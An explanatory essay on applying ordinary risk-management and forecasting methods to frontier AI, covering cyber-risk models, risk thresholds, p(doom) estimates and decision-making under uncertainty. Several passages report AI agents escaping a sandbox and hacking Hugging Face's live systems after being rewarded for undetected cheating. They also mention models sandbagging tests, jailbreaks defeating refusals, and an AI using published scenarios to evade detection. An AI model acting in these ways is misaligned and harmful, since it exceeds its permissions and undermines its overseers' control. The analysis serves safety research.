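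The two reviews disagree about deregulation. In 2023 the Fed blamed looser rules that followed a 2018 law, and estimated that under the older rules SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. Starling concluded that the 2018 changes did not cause the supervisors' delays. Both could be right, since a bank can have both weaker rules and slow supervisors. But outsiders can't check Starling's evidence, because the Fed has released only preliminary findings. Michelle Bowman, the Fed official who presented them, is trying to roll back rules introduced after 2008, according to Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*.

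Bowman has since gone further, saying that supervisors raised 54 matters with SVB from 2019 onwards and that none addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks (Ritz Herald, *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*). But the 2023 review lists six findings from November 2021 on how SVB managed liquidity and one from November 2022 on its interest-rate models. Her claim is true only if criticizing how a bank measures a risk doesn't count as addressing that risk.

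### Green swans

In *The green swan* (2020), a book published by the Bank for International Settlements, Patrick Bolton and colleagues proposed a category, the green swan, for climate change. As with a black swan, analysts cannot estimate the losses from past data. But with a green swan, people can be highly confident that some of the damage will come, even though they don't know when or in what form. Bolton and colleagues add that climate catastrophes could threaten human survival, and the harm could spread through chain reactions too complex to predict.

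Among AI hazards, this describes cyberattack best. AI agents have already broken into hundreds of systems, so more damage is close to certain, though its timing, form and size are not. The description fits engineered pandemics and loss of control less well. Confidence about climate change rests on physics and measured warming. Nobody has a comparable theory showing that someone will use AI to release a deadly pathogen, or that agents will permanently escape human control. Even the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought a catastrophe of either kind by 2030 was much less likely than not. People can prepare for these hazards without claiming they are inevitable.

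### What capital cannot absorb

Bolton and colleagues warn that central banks might respond to a climate crisis by buying assets that had lost their value, and that this would soon stop helping because money cannot reverse the physical damage. The comparison between finance and AI is limited in the same way, because money cannot reverse physical damage caused by AI either. Whoever has capital can make up a financial loss. When SVB failed, for example, the US government guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, and customers got their money back.

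Some of the harm from the 2008 crisis was harder to repair. Rescuing the banks did not give back the homes that about four million American families had lost by early 2011. Deaths cannot be reversed at all. If an AI company held $100 billion in reserve and someone used its model to start an epidemic, the money could pay for hospital care and compensate families. It would save lives only if someone spent it in time on preventing the attack or on preparations such as vaccines and protective equipment.

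## How would ordinary risk management be applied to frontier AI?

An AI company that followed ordinary risk management would set a limit on acceptable risk, work out how its model could harm people, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. It would then add safeguards until the estimated risk fell below the limit. Companies already do parts of this, but they mostly measure what a model can do without estimating how much harm will follow.

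### The five steps

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers' practice with the five steps in international risk-management standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. It finds unsolved problems at every step.

In planning, a company decides what its model is for, who could be harmed and how much risk to accept. Under safety standards, it should also consider foreseeable misuse. This is difficult for a model with no single purpose, especially when other firms build products on it, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. AI companies also do not usually state the risk they would accept as a probability of harm. The British nuclear regulator, by contrast, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly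 acceptable.

Identification means listing the hazards and the events they could lead to. Companies concentrate on dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and on tendencies, such as deliberately doing badly on tests. They look less systematically at the tools and access a model will have. Access mattered in the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI already knew its agents could hack but had put them in a sandbox they could escape from. Databases of past AI incidents can help identify other hazards, but many depend on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted publicity.

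The third step, analysis, should produce an estimate of likelihood and severity, but in practice companies test the model's abilities. A test can show that a model can do something, but a model that fails may still have the ability, because testers may have given it fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than later users will have. Outside assessors could catch such mistakes, but the developer often chooses and pays them, and may be able to stop them from publishing unfavorable results.

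The company then compares its findings with the limits it set and decides whether to release the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin, which is extra distance from a limit to allow for errors in the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out this margin. Developers also rarely add up the risks, so a model could fall just below the limits for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control without anyone having decided whether all three together were acceptable. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and even less is known about how they make that decision.

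Safety engineers prefer removing a hazard to putting a guard around it, and prefer a guard to a warning label. An AI company can try to remove a hazard by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. There is some evidence that this works for complex scientific knowledge, but it works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is closer to a guard, and users can often get around it. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

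Companies also monitor their models, but monitoring reduces risk only if someone acts on its alarms. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but staff let the test continue.

After adding safeguards, the company should assess the risk again. If it is still too high, the company adds more safeguards or does not release the model.

Chin recommends traditional techniques for risks that follow a fairly direct path from hazard to harm, and puts biological weapons in this group. For risks that arise from feedback between many systems, Chin suggests methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for failures of control across a whole system instead of tracing one chain of events.

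### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies mostly decide when to act by using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger added safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For cyberattacks, the two might look like this:

- *Capability threshold:* the model can take over a company's network without human help.
- *Risk threshold:* the model adds no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion.

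A company can test a model's abilities in a laboratory. To assess its risk, the company would also have to estimate how many attackers will get the model, how many will attempt an attack, how good their targets' defences are and how much damage they will do. The same model is much less dangerous when only a hundred vetted researchers can use it than when it is on the open internet. Its risk can also rise without any change in its abilities, for instance if someone steals the weights.

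OpenAI used a capability threshold for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability in its safety framework. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with plans to extend access to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

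OpenAI knew from the designation that Astra needed more protection, but not how much risk would remain afterwards. To estimate the remaining risk, OpenAI would need to know how often people can get around the refusals and what they could then do. The restriction still makes sense without this estimate because it reduces the number of people who could misuse the most dangerous version.

A company could also use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. It would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then use a model of how attacks happen to determine what level of AI capability would push the risk above it. That capability level would become the capability threshold, and outsiders could check the reasoning behind it.

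### A worked example

The simplest way to estimate the risk from cyberattacks is to multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the average loss per successful attack. Businesses already use a more detailed version of this calculation, called Factor Analysis of Information Risk, to express cyber risk in money. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes much of the demand for such figures to insurers.

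Suppose that criminals attack a particular industry 1,000 times a year. AI then makes attacks cheaper and more effective, and the AI company responds with a safeguard that halves their chance of success. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Attacks per year | Chance of success | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1% | $20 million | $200 million |
| With AI | 1,500 | 2% | $20 million | $600 million |
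| With AI and the safeguard | 1,500 | 1% | $20 million | $300 million |

AI adds $400 million a year to the industry's expected loss, and the safeguard removes $300 million of that. The expected loss is still $100 million a year higher than before because there are more attacks.

An analyst could base the first row partly on attack records from police, insurers and security companies, although some victims don't report attacks. The 1 percent success rate is harder to establish because it depends on the number of failed attacks, which attackers don't report and targets may not notice.

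The second row is mostly guesswork. A laboratory can measure how many hacking tasks a model completes, but not how many more criminals will attack as a result. The effect of the safeguard is also a guess until someone has seen it work against real attackers. If AI raised the success rate to 4 percent, the expected loss would be $1.2 billion without the safeguard and $600 million with it. The analyst's estimate of the total would be off by a factor of two, but the safeguard would still cut the loss in half, as the analyst predicted.

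Even the average loss may be unreliable if losses have a fat tail. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $10 million and the other costs $10 billion. Half of the $20 million average comes from that one attack. At ten successful attacks a year, a $10 billion attack happens about once a century, so an analyst's records probably wouldn't include one. At 30 a year, as in the second row, it happens about once every 33 years.

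### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents more detailed versions of this calculation for nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project.

For each kind of attack, the team did the following:

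1. They estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage, all without useful help from AI. They drew on crime reports, security companies' data and past cases, and had an expert review each model.
2. They divided the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving from one computer to another.
3. They chose two existing tests of AI hacking ability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws.
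4. They asked for estimates of how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty.
5. They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from the ranges that the estimators gave. This produced a range of possible yearly losses.

The second step matters because an attacker has to succeed at every necessary stage. If an attack has five stages and a 50 percent chance of passing each one, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If AI modestly improves the chance at each stage, to 60 percent, the attack succeeds almost 8 percent of the time, which is more than double the original rate.

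Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make the estimates, and nine agreed. They worked on a single model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 estimates from each expert. Every estimate included a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. Because this process takes weeks or months, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts for the other eight kinds of attack. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

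The estimates implied that the best AI available in October 2025 would increase the expected loss in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase for phishing. No single factor explained most of the increases. In some models AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

In the other two models, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most extreme losses and lowered the average. The fall may therefore be partly due to how they handled uncertainty.

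The team could compare human and simulated experts on the small-business model. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, with an average difference within 6 percent. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 percent lower. Human experts also predicted much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight models may therefore be too low, but the human estimates were not always careful either. One expert apparently ignored the starting value without AI and gave a figure three times lower.

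Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They list several reasons why the numbers could be wrong:

- They assumed that attackers could use everything the AI was capable of, without safeguards.
- They did not model how defenders would respond, including by using AI themselves.
- Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, which phishing depends on.
- They asked experts about average losses, which is a poor way to capture rare and extremely large ones.

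The most serious gap is the lack of data on how solving harder test puzzles affects the number of successful crimes, so that link depends entirely on the estimators' judgement. The test scores are also out of date. The best systems in the study solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench, whereas in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated company network.

The models also cannot cover a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, which Murray and colleagues say would require a different approach.

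### Estimating in broad bands

The cyber models describe a few known attacks in great detail. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) instead look for as many kinds of harm as possible and estimate each one roughly, because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Wisakanto and colleagues started from the event trees and fault trees used at nuclear plants, but a large AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change when developers retrain it, and it may fail in ways the engineers left out of their trees. They compare assessing such a model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

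Their method has three main parts. The first is a structured search for hazards. Assessors go through the model's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each one, they imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, keep the others fixed, and ask what harm would become possible. They also consider what could happen if the model succeeded at something harmful or failed at something useful. The Hugging Face breach involved both, since the agents hacked skilfully but were wrong about what the automated scorer would check.

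The assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the model and backwards from the harm. Finally, they place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Broad bands avoid the false precision of a single figure, but they can produce a very wide range of expected losses. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of an accident between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, and the damage between $1 billion and $10 billion. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $10 million a year. That range may be enough to show that one hazard is worse than another, but it is too wide to show whether the model is below a limit of $1 million a year.

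### Why a small increase can mislead

Many AI companies consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. This can be sensible, because withholding a model that only repeats what a search engine already provides may do little good. In the worked example, the marginal risk from AI was $400 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it.

How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. When the baseline moves, total risk can keep rising even though each increase looks small.

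Suppose a company allows any model that adds no more than 10 percent to the risk from its previous one. The expected loss starts at $200 million a year, and the company then releases eight models, each exactly at the limit. Every model passes, but the expected loss rises to about $429 million a year (200 × 1.1^8). By the seventh model, it is already almost double the original $200 million.

Competition makes the problem worse. If one company releases a dangerous model, a second can argue that its equally capable model adds no risk, since attackers could already use the first. A third can then make the same argument. Both arguments are partly right, but attackers now have three models to choose from and need to get around only one company's safeguards.

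European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. This rule works well if existing systems are already acceptably safe, since a new train then can't make things worse. No one has established that existing frontier AI systems are acceptably safe. A company can still report marginal risk, but it should measure that risk from a fixed date and publish the total risk as well.

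### The case for ordinary methods

Murray and colleagues think publishing uncertain numbers is better than publishing none, because experts can then see where they disagree. Two people may both say that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware, but one may mean a 20 percent increase and the other a tenfold one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, adds that such vague predictions are hard to prove wrong, so nobody learns much from them.

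They also point out that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods. The *Reactor Safety Study* supports this argument. Its overall risk estimate was unreliable, but it correctly drew attention to small leaks and human error. An AI risk model could similarly help by showing defenders which stage of an attack to block, even if its estimate of the total loss was badly wrong.

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on companies to attempt a much harder calculation before building a highly advanced AI: the probability that they would lose control of it. He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who considered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Those physicists could use what they knew about nuclear reactions, but AI companies have no comparable theory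 of when a system will escape control, so their answers would depend heavily on expert judgement. Still, a company that had to publish the calculation would have to reveal its assumptions.

Others support ordinary precautions but distrust the numbers. In a 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two longtime critics of environmental predictions of apocalypse argue that new risks usually look a lot like old ones. They say they are not experts on AI. They argue that the Hugging Face agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades, because training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. They also consider many of the remedies familiar, such as better security and closer supervision.

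The essay also argues that the debate pays too much attention to human extinction. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity, and would be just as important to prevent. Looking beyond extinction makes AI risk easier to manage in one respect, because governments already have experience with many of the disasters that AI could make more likely.

The essay is right that OpenAI did not need a theory of machine consciousness to secure its network. But familiar methods can still combine in a new way, as when the agents began to coordinate. The essay also compares tests like OpenAI's to test flights, which push a prototype to its limits to find its weaknesses. But test pilots usually fly well away from the public, while OpenAI's agents broke into another company's live systems.

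### Safeguards without a track record

Ordinary risk management also requires a company to know how well its safeguards work. An aircraft engineer can look up how often a valve has failed over many years of service. Ziosi and colleagues found that many AI safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. In the worked example, the safeguard's effect made a difference of $300 million a year but was one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

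Testing can provide some evidence that a safeguard works. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attacks, a company would need about 3,000 independent test attacks without a single failure (0.999^3,000 is about 5 percent), which is possible with automated testing. But the result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and unlike a valve, a safeguard faces attackers who look for different ones. Once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it, so a safeguard that stopped every attack last month might stop very few this month.

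Some methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model suppress it in most situations, but a determined user can often bring it back with the right prompts or a small amount of extra training. A company that tested only ordinary requests would conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Some developers now write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries have used them for decades. A safety case helps outsiders find weak assumptions, but it can't rule out a danger that its writers never considered. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases for AI could create a false sense of safety.

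Companies can build a track record by releasing models gradually and recording every safeguard failure. A restricted release such as Astra's gives OpenAI a chance to do this while fewer people can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI should learn a fair amount about common kinds of misuse, but it will learn much less about catastrophic misuse because the users it trusts with those abilities are the least likely to attempt it.

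## What can be done when no reliable probability exists?

Models of cyber risk can start from records of real attacks. No such records exist for human extinction caused by AI, but people often estimate its probability, which they call p(doom). Governments have to decide how much to trust these estimates and what to use instead if they don't trust them.

### Why past cases and theory fall short

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these probabilities. They don't object to extinction forecasts as research or as a guide for private companies. But a government that restricted open-weight models would burden people who benefit from them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it would owe those people a justification.

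A forecaster could try to justify an estimate by pointing to similar past cases, as Knight's insurer did with fires. For car accidents, choosing different records might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, defends loose comparisons even for events as unusual as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction caused by AI is far less like anything in the past than the Soviet collapse was.

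A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often a much larger one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this is much shakier than the physics of asteroids and doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

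### How far apart the estimates are

Without cases or theory, forecasters have to use their own judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) cites two studies of the risk by 2100. In one, from March 2024, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues compared people sceptical of AI risk with people concerned about it. The other reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, spent months trying to change each other's minds.

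| Group | Study | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 2024 study | 0.1 percent |
| Concerned | 2024 study | 25 percent |
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 tournament | 0.38 percent |
| AI experts (median) | 2022 tournament | 3 percent |

The concerned group's estimate is 250 times as high as the sceptics'. AI experts in the tournament also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them estimated the probability at 12 percent or more, and another quarter at 0.25 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

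The two studies may have measured slightly different things. Lohn calls the outcome in the 2024 study an "existential catastrophe" in one place and "extinction" in another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that existential risk also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. An estimate for existential catastrophe should therefore be at least as high as one for extinction. That could explain part of the difference between the studies, but not the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group.

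Newer estimates don't provide a reliable probability either. Those that Saeri and colleagues collected in late 2025 cover catastrophes far smaller than extinction. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* lists individual estimates ranging from 0 percent (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 95–100 percent (the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky). It also gives a mean of about 14 percent among AI researchers but doesn't name the survey.

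Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the common practice of checking past predictions does not show which forecaster to trust about rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million event at 1 percent, which is 10,000 times too high. Such events would be a small part of the forecaster's record, so it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

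This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If someone gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and the estimates were right, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that none of them happened (0.99^300). A test made up entirely of rare events could therefore reveal the exaggeration quite quickly. It would still be weak evidence about the accuracy of extinction estimates, because someone who is good at estimating the odds of dam failures may know nothing about superintelligent AI.

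Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't examine why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. That is a reasonable political view, but it isn't evidence that the true risk is small. A reader commenting on their essay similarly asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

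### When a rough range is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that people can, in principle, give probabilities to unique events. They disagree with him about whether such rough estimates are good enough to act on.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to use unreliable probabilities. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers warned that launching in cold weather was dangerous. They had no large trials from which to calculate the odds, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice, so a government can't avoid the decision by waiting for a better estimate.

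A decision may need only a rough range. Suppose experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster anywhere between 0.1 and 25 percent, and a government is considering two measures that would each halve it. (The numbers are invented.)

- The first costs $100 million. It is worth paying for if the chance of disaster is above 0.02 percent, because half of 0.02 percent of $1 trillion is $100 million. Every expert's estimate is above that.
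- The second costs $20 billion, so the chance has to be above 4 percent. Now the experts' disagreement matters.

The first measure could also work less well than expected and still break even. At the lowest estimate, it would need to reduce the chance of disaster by only a tenth.

This supports precautions with small downsides but gives less help with those that have large downsides, such as halting AI development, for which Narayanan and Kapoor most want a justification. They also warn that if someone treats extinction as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify almost any policy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but this reply depends on the estimates in dispute.

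*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a case that supports Murray and colleagues' view that using numbers helps people see where they disagree. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies in California had long been unable to agree on a plan. After analysts built a model, discussion turned to specific assumptions and options. Twenty of the 22 organisations eventually supported the same plan, and the state made it law. But their dispute was over a familiar kind of problem, so people could check more of the model's assumptions than they could with a model of an AI takeover.

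*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that people who dismiss the danger should be equally clear about why. They may be confident that the risk is negligible, or they may think society should ignore it even if it isn't. The first position is a claim about the world, so it needs evidence just as a high estimate of the risk does.

### Belief and plausibility

One way to express uncertainty is to give a range, as Wisakanto and colleagues do with their broad bands. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses the example of an evaluator who puts the chance of a model giving inaccurate information at between 25 and 50 percent. Inaccurate information is then at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and no more likely than heads in a single toss.

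Lohn recommends a method that also separates the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. He explains it with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- *Belief* measures the evidence for a statement. The die has at least one star on its six sides, so Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, or about 17 percent.
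- *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Two sides are certainly blank, but the other four could all have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or about 67 percent.
- To estimate the *probability*, the observer could assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones. One of the three visible sides has a star, which gives 1/3, or about 33 percent.

The gap of 3/6 between Belief and Plausibility represents the observer's ignorance. If the observer looked at the other three sides, the gap would disappear and all three measures would be equal.

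Lohn applies this to AI by writing an expert's view as a triplet of numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
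| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Two experts could both estimate a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. The first claims to have all the relevant knowledge and has strong evidence against a catastrophe. The second has almost no evidence either way, and so almost no grounds for ruling one out. A policymaker could treat the first estimate like a bet at known odds. Given the second, it would make more sense to fund research and avoid commitments that are hard to reverse, since new evidence could easily change the estimate.

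The same method shows that people can give very different probabilities of a catastrophe and still agree about the evidence for one. A sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give a probability of 0.1 percent, and a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give 25 percent. They have the same Belief, but the sceptic sees much more evidence that things will go well. Lohn doesn't claim that the real groups thought this way, since nobody asked them for triplets. The 2024 study suggests that their reasons did differ. The concerned group gave weight to cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly.

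### What the triplets cannot fix

The matching probabilities in the table depend on Lohn's formula, which leaves out ignorance. If he divided the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the first expert's probability would stay at 25 percent, but the second's would rise to almost 50 percent (0.001 + 0.498). Neither formula is obviously right when an expert knows so little.

Combining experts' estimates is even harder. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent, because neither expert offers evidence against it. If the remainder represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief is only 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule for handling their disagreement. An analyst who has only the original percentages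 can't tell which result is right.

One of these rules, Dempster's rule, discards conflicting evidence and scales up what is left. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that this can give badly wrong results. In his example, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1 percent chance. Another is 99 percent sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1 percent chance. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, so under the rule it becomes 100 percent certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

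Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that experts would still be guessing at the numbers. Their guesses may even be less accurate than their probability estimates, because they have had more practice with probabilities. The most useful part of his proposal, which needs no calculation, is that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

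### Possibilities missing from the model

Even a triplet requires a clear idea of what could happen. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who list four ways in which humanity could survive advanced AI:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
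4. People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25 percent.

That calculation depends on how the analyst describes the four possibilities. Some methods of detecting dangerous AI would use AI, and Grossi argues that these would not work if nobody had made AI safe. If half of the detection methods use AI, the chance that detection fails rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25 to 9.375 percent. Grossi calls this roughly a 33 percent increase, but it is a 50 percent increase.

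A larger problem is not knowing all the possibilities, which Grossi calls state-space uncertainty. An analyst could add a fifth entry for "other ways to survive" and give it a 50 percent chance of failing too, which would halve the chance of destruction to 3.125 percent. But if that entry contained four separate ways to survive, each with the same chance of failing, the result would be 0.39 percent. The estimate would fall to a sixteenth of its original value without any new evidence about AI. Unlisted dangers could also raise the estimate. For example, the model counts a halt in AI progress as survival, although weaker AI could still help someone start a devastating war or epidemic.

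Option uncertainty means not knowing what a policy will lead to. Grossi gives the example of a failed ban, in which governments restrict AI research after an accident and funding dries up, but a powerful AI eventually appears anyway, mostly by improving itself. By then, people's methods for controlling it are outdated because they stopped studying the problem. The ban has weakened a later safeguard, an effect that a calculation would leave out if it only considered whether the ban works or fails. A ban might still be worthwhile, since it could succeed or give people time to prepare, but a government considering one should also ask how research on controlling AI would continue.

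### Dark speculation

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that analysts of catastrophic AI risk usually express this kind of uncertainty through stories and scenarios, which are hard to use for comparing policies. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose giving such stories to people who estimate losses for a living. They divide catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. The aim is to keep moving events from the last group into the second:

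1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or part of a government, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would cause.
3. The underwriters also watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimates.
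6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

Suppose that known kinds of AI incident happen twice a year and cost $50 million each, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. A new story describes an event with a 1 in 200 chance per year and a cost of $20 billion. It adds another $100 million a year, so an analyst who counted only past incidents would have seen half the expected loss. (These numbers are also invented.)

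The US Treasury already runs a similar exercise for terrorism insurance. One scenario described a car bomb spreading radioactive material in Atlanta and specified the street corner, time and wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, but insurers know which properties and workers they cover there. The exercise mainly covered losses, but did not test whether underwriters could estimate the probability of an attack, which is harder.

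Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and underwriters to work separately so that the underwriters can dismiss frightening but far-fetched stories. Their mathematical comparison favours this process over relying on past events alone, but it largely assumes that the underwriters' errors average out. If underwriters consistently overestimated the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect forecasters do, each new story could make the total risk estimate less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues consider this possibility and warn that an imagined apocalypse alone doesn't justify the strictest rules.

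A detailed story can reveal a step at which someone could prevent the disaster, which is useful even if nobody trusts the probability. But detail also makes a story less likely. A bomb on one particular street corner at one particular time is almost impossible, so underwriters have to estimate the chance of a whole class of similar attacks without counting any of them twice.

Publishing the stories could also help attackers. An AI system trying to avoid detection might read them and choose a method that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, though fewer people could then check or improve them.

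### Choosing policies that work in many futures

Robust decision making is a method for finding a policy that performs acceptably across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best policy in the most likely one. It belongs to the field of decision-making under deep uncertainty, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes as one response to the huge number of actions and explanations a policymaker could consider. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, then change the policy and test it again.

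A simplified example has three policies and three futures. The numbers are invented total costs in billions of dollars, including the cost of the policy itself. A policy's regret in each future is its total cost minus that of the lowest-cost policy in that future.

| Policy | AI misuse stays minor | Frequent serious cyberattacks | A catastrophic cyberattack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
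| No new measures | 0 | 40 | 500 | 380 |
| Backup systems for hospitals and power companies | 5 | 15 | 150 | 30 |
| Halt to training more capable models | 100 | 105 | 120 | 100 |

The backups are the best policy in only one of the three futures, but they are close to the best in the other two. The government can reach this conclusion without estimating how likely each future is.

The analysts would then look for what could make the backups a bad choice. If the backups mostly failed in a catastrophic attack, for instance, the cost might be $300 billion instead of $150 billion. Their largest regret would rise to $180 billion, and the halt would look better. Testing the backups against a very large attack would therefore be more useful than asking another panel for the probability of one.

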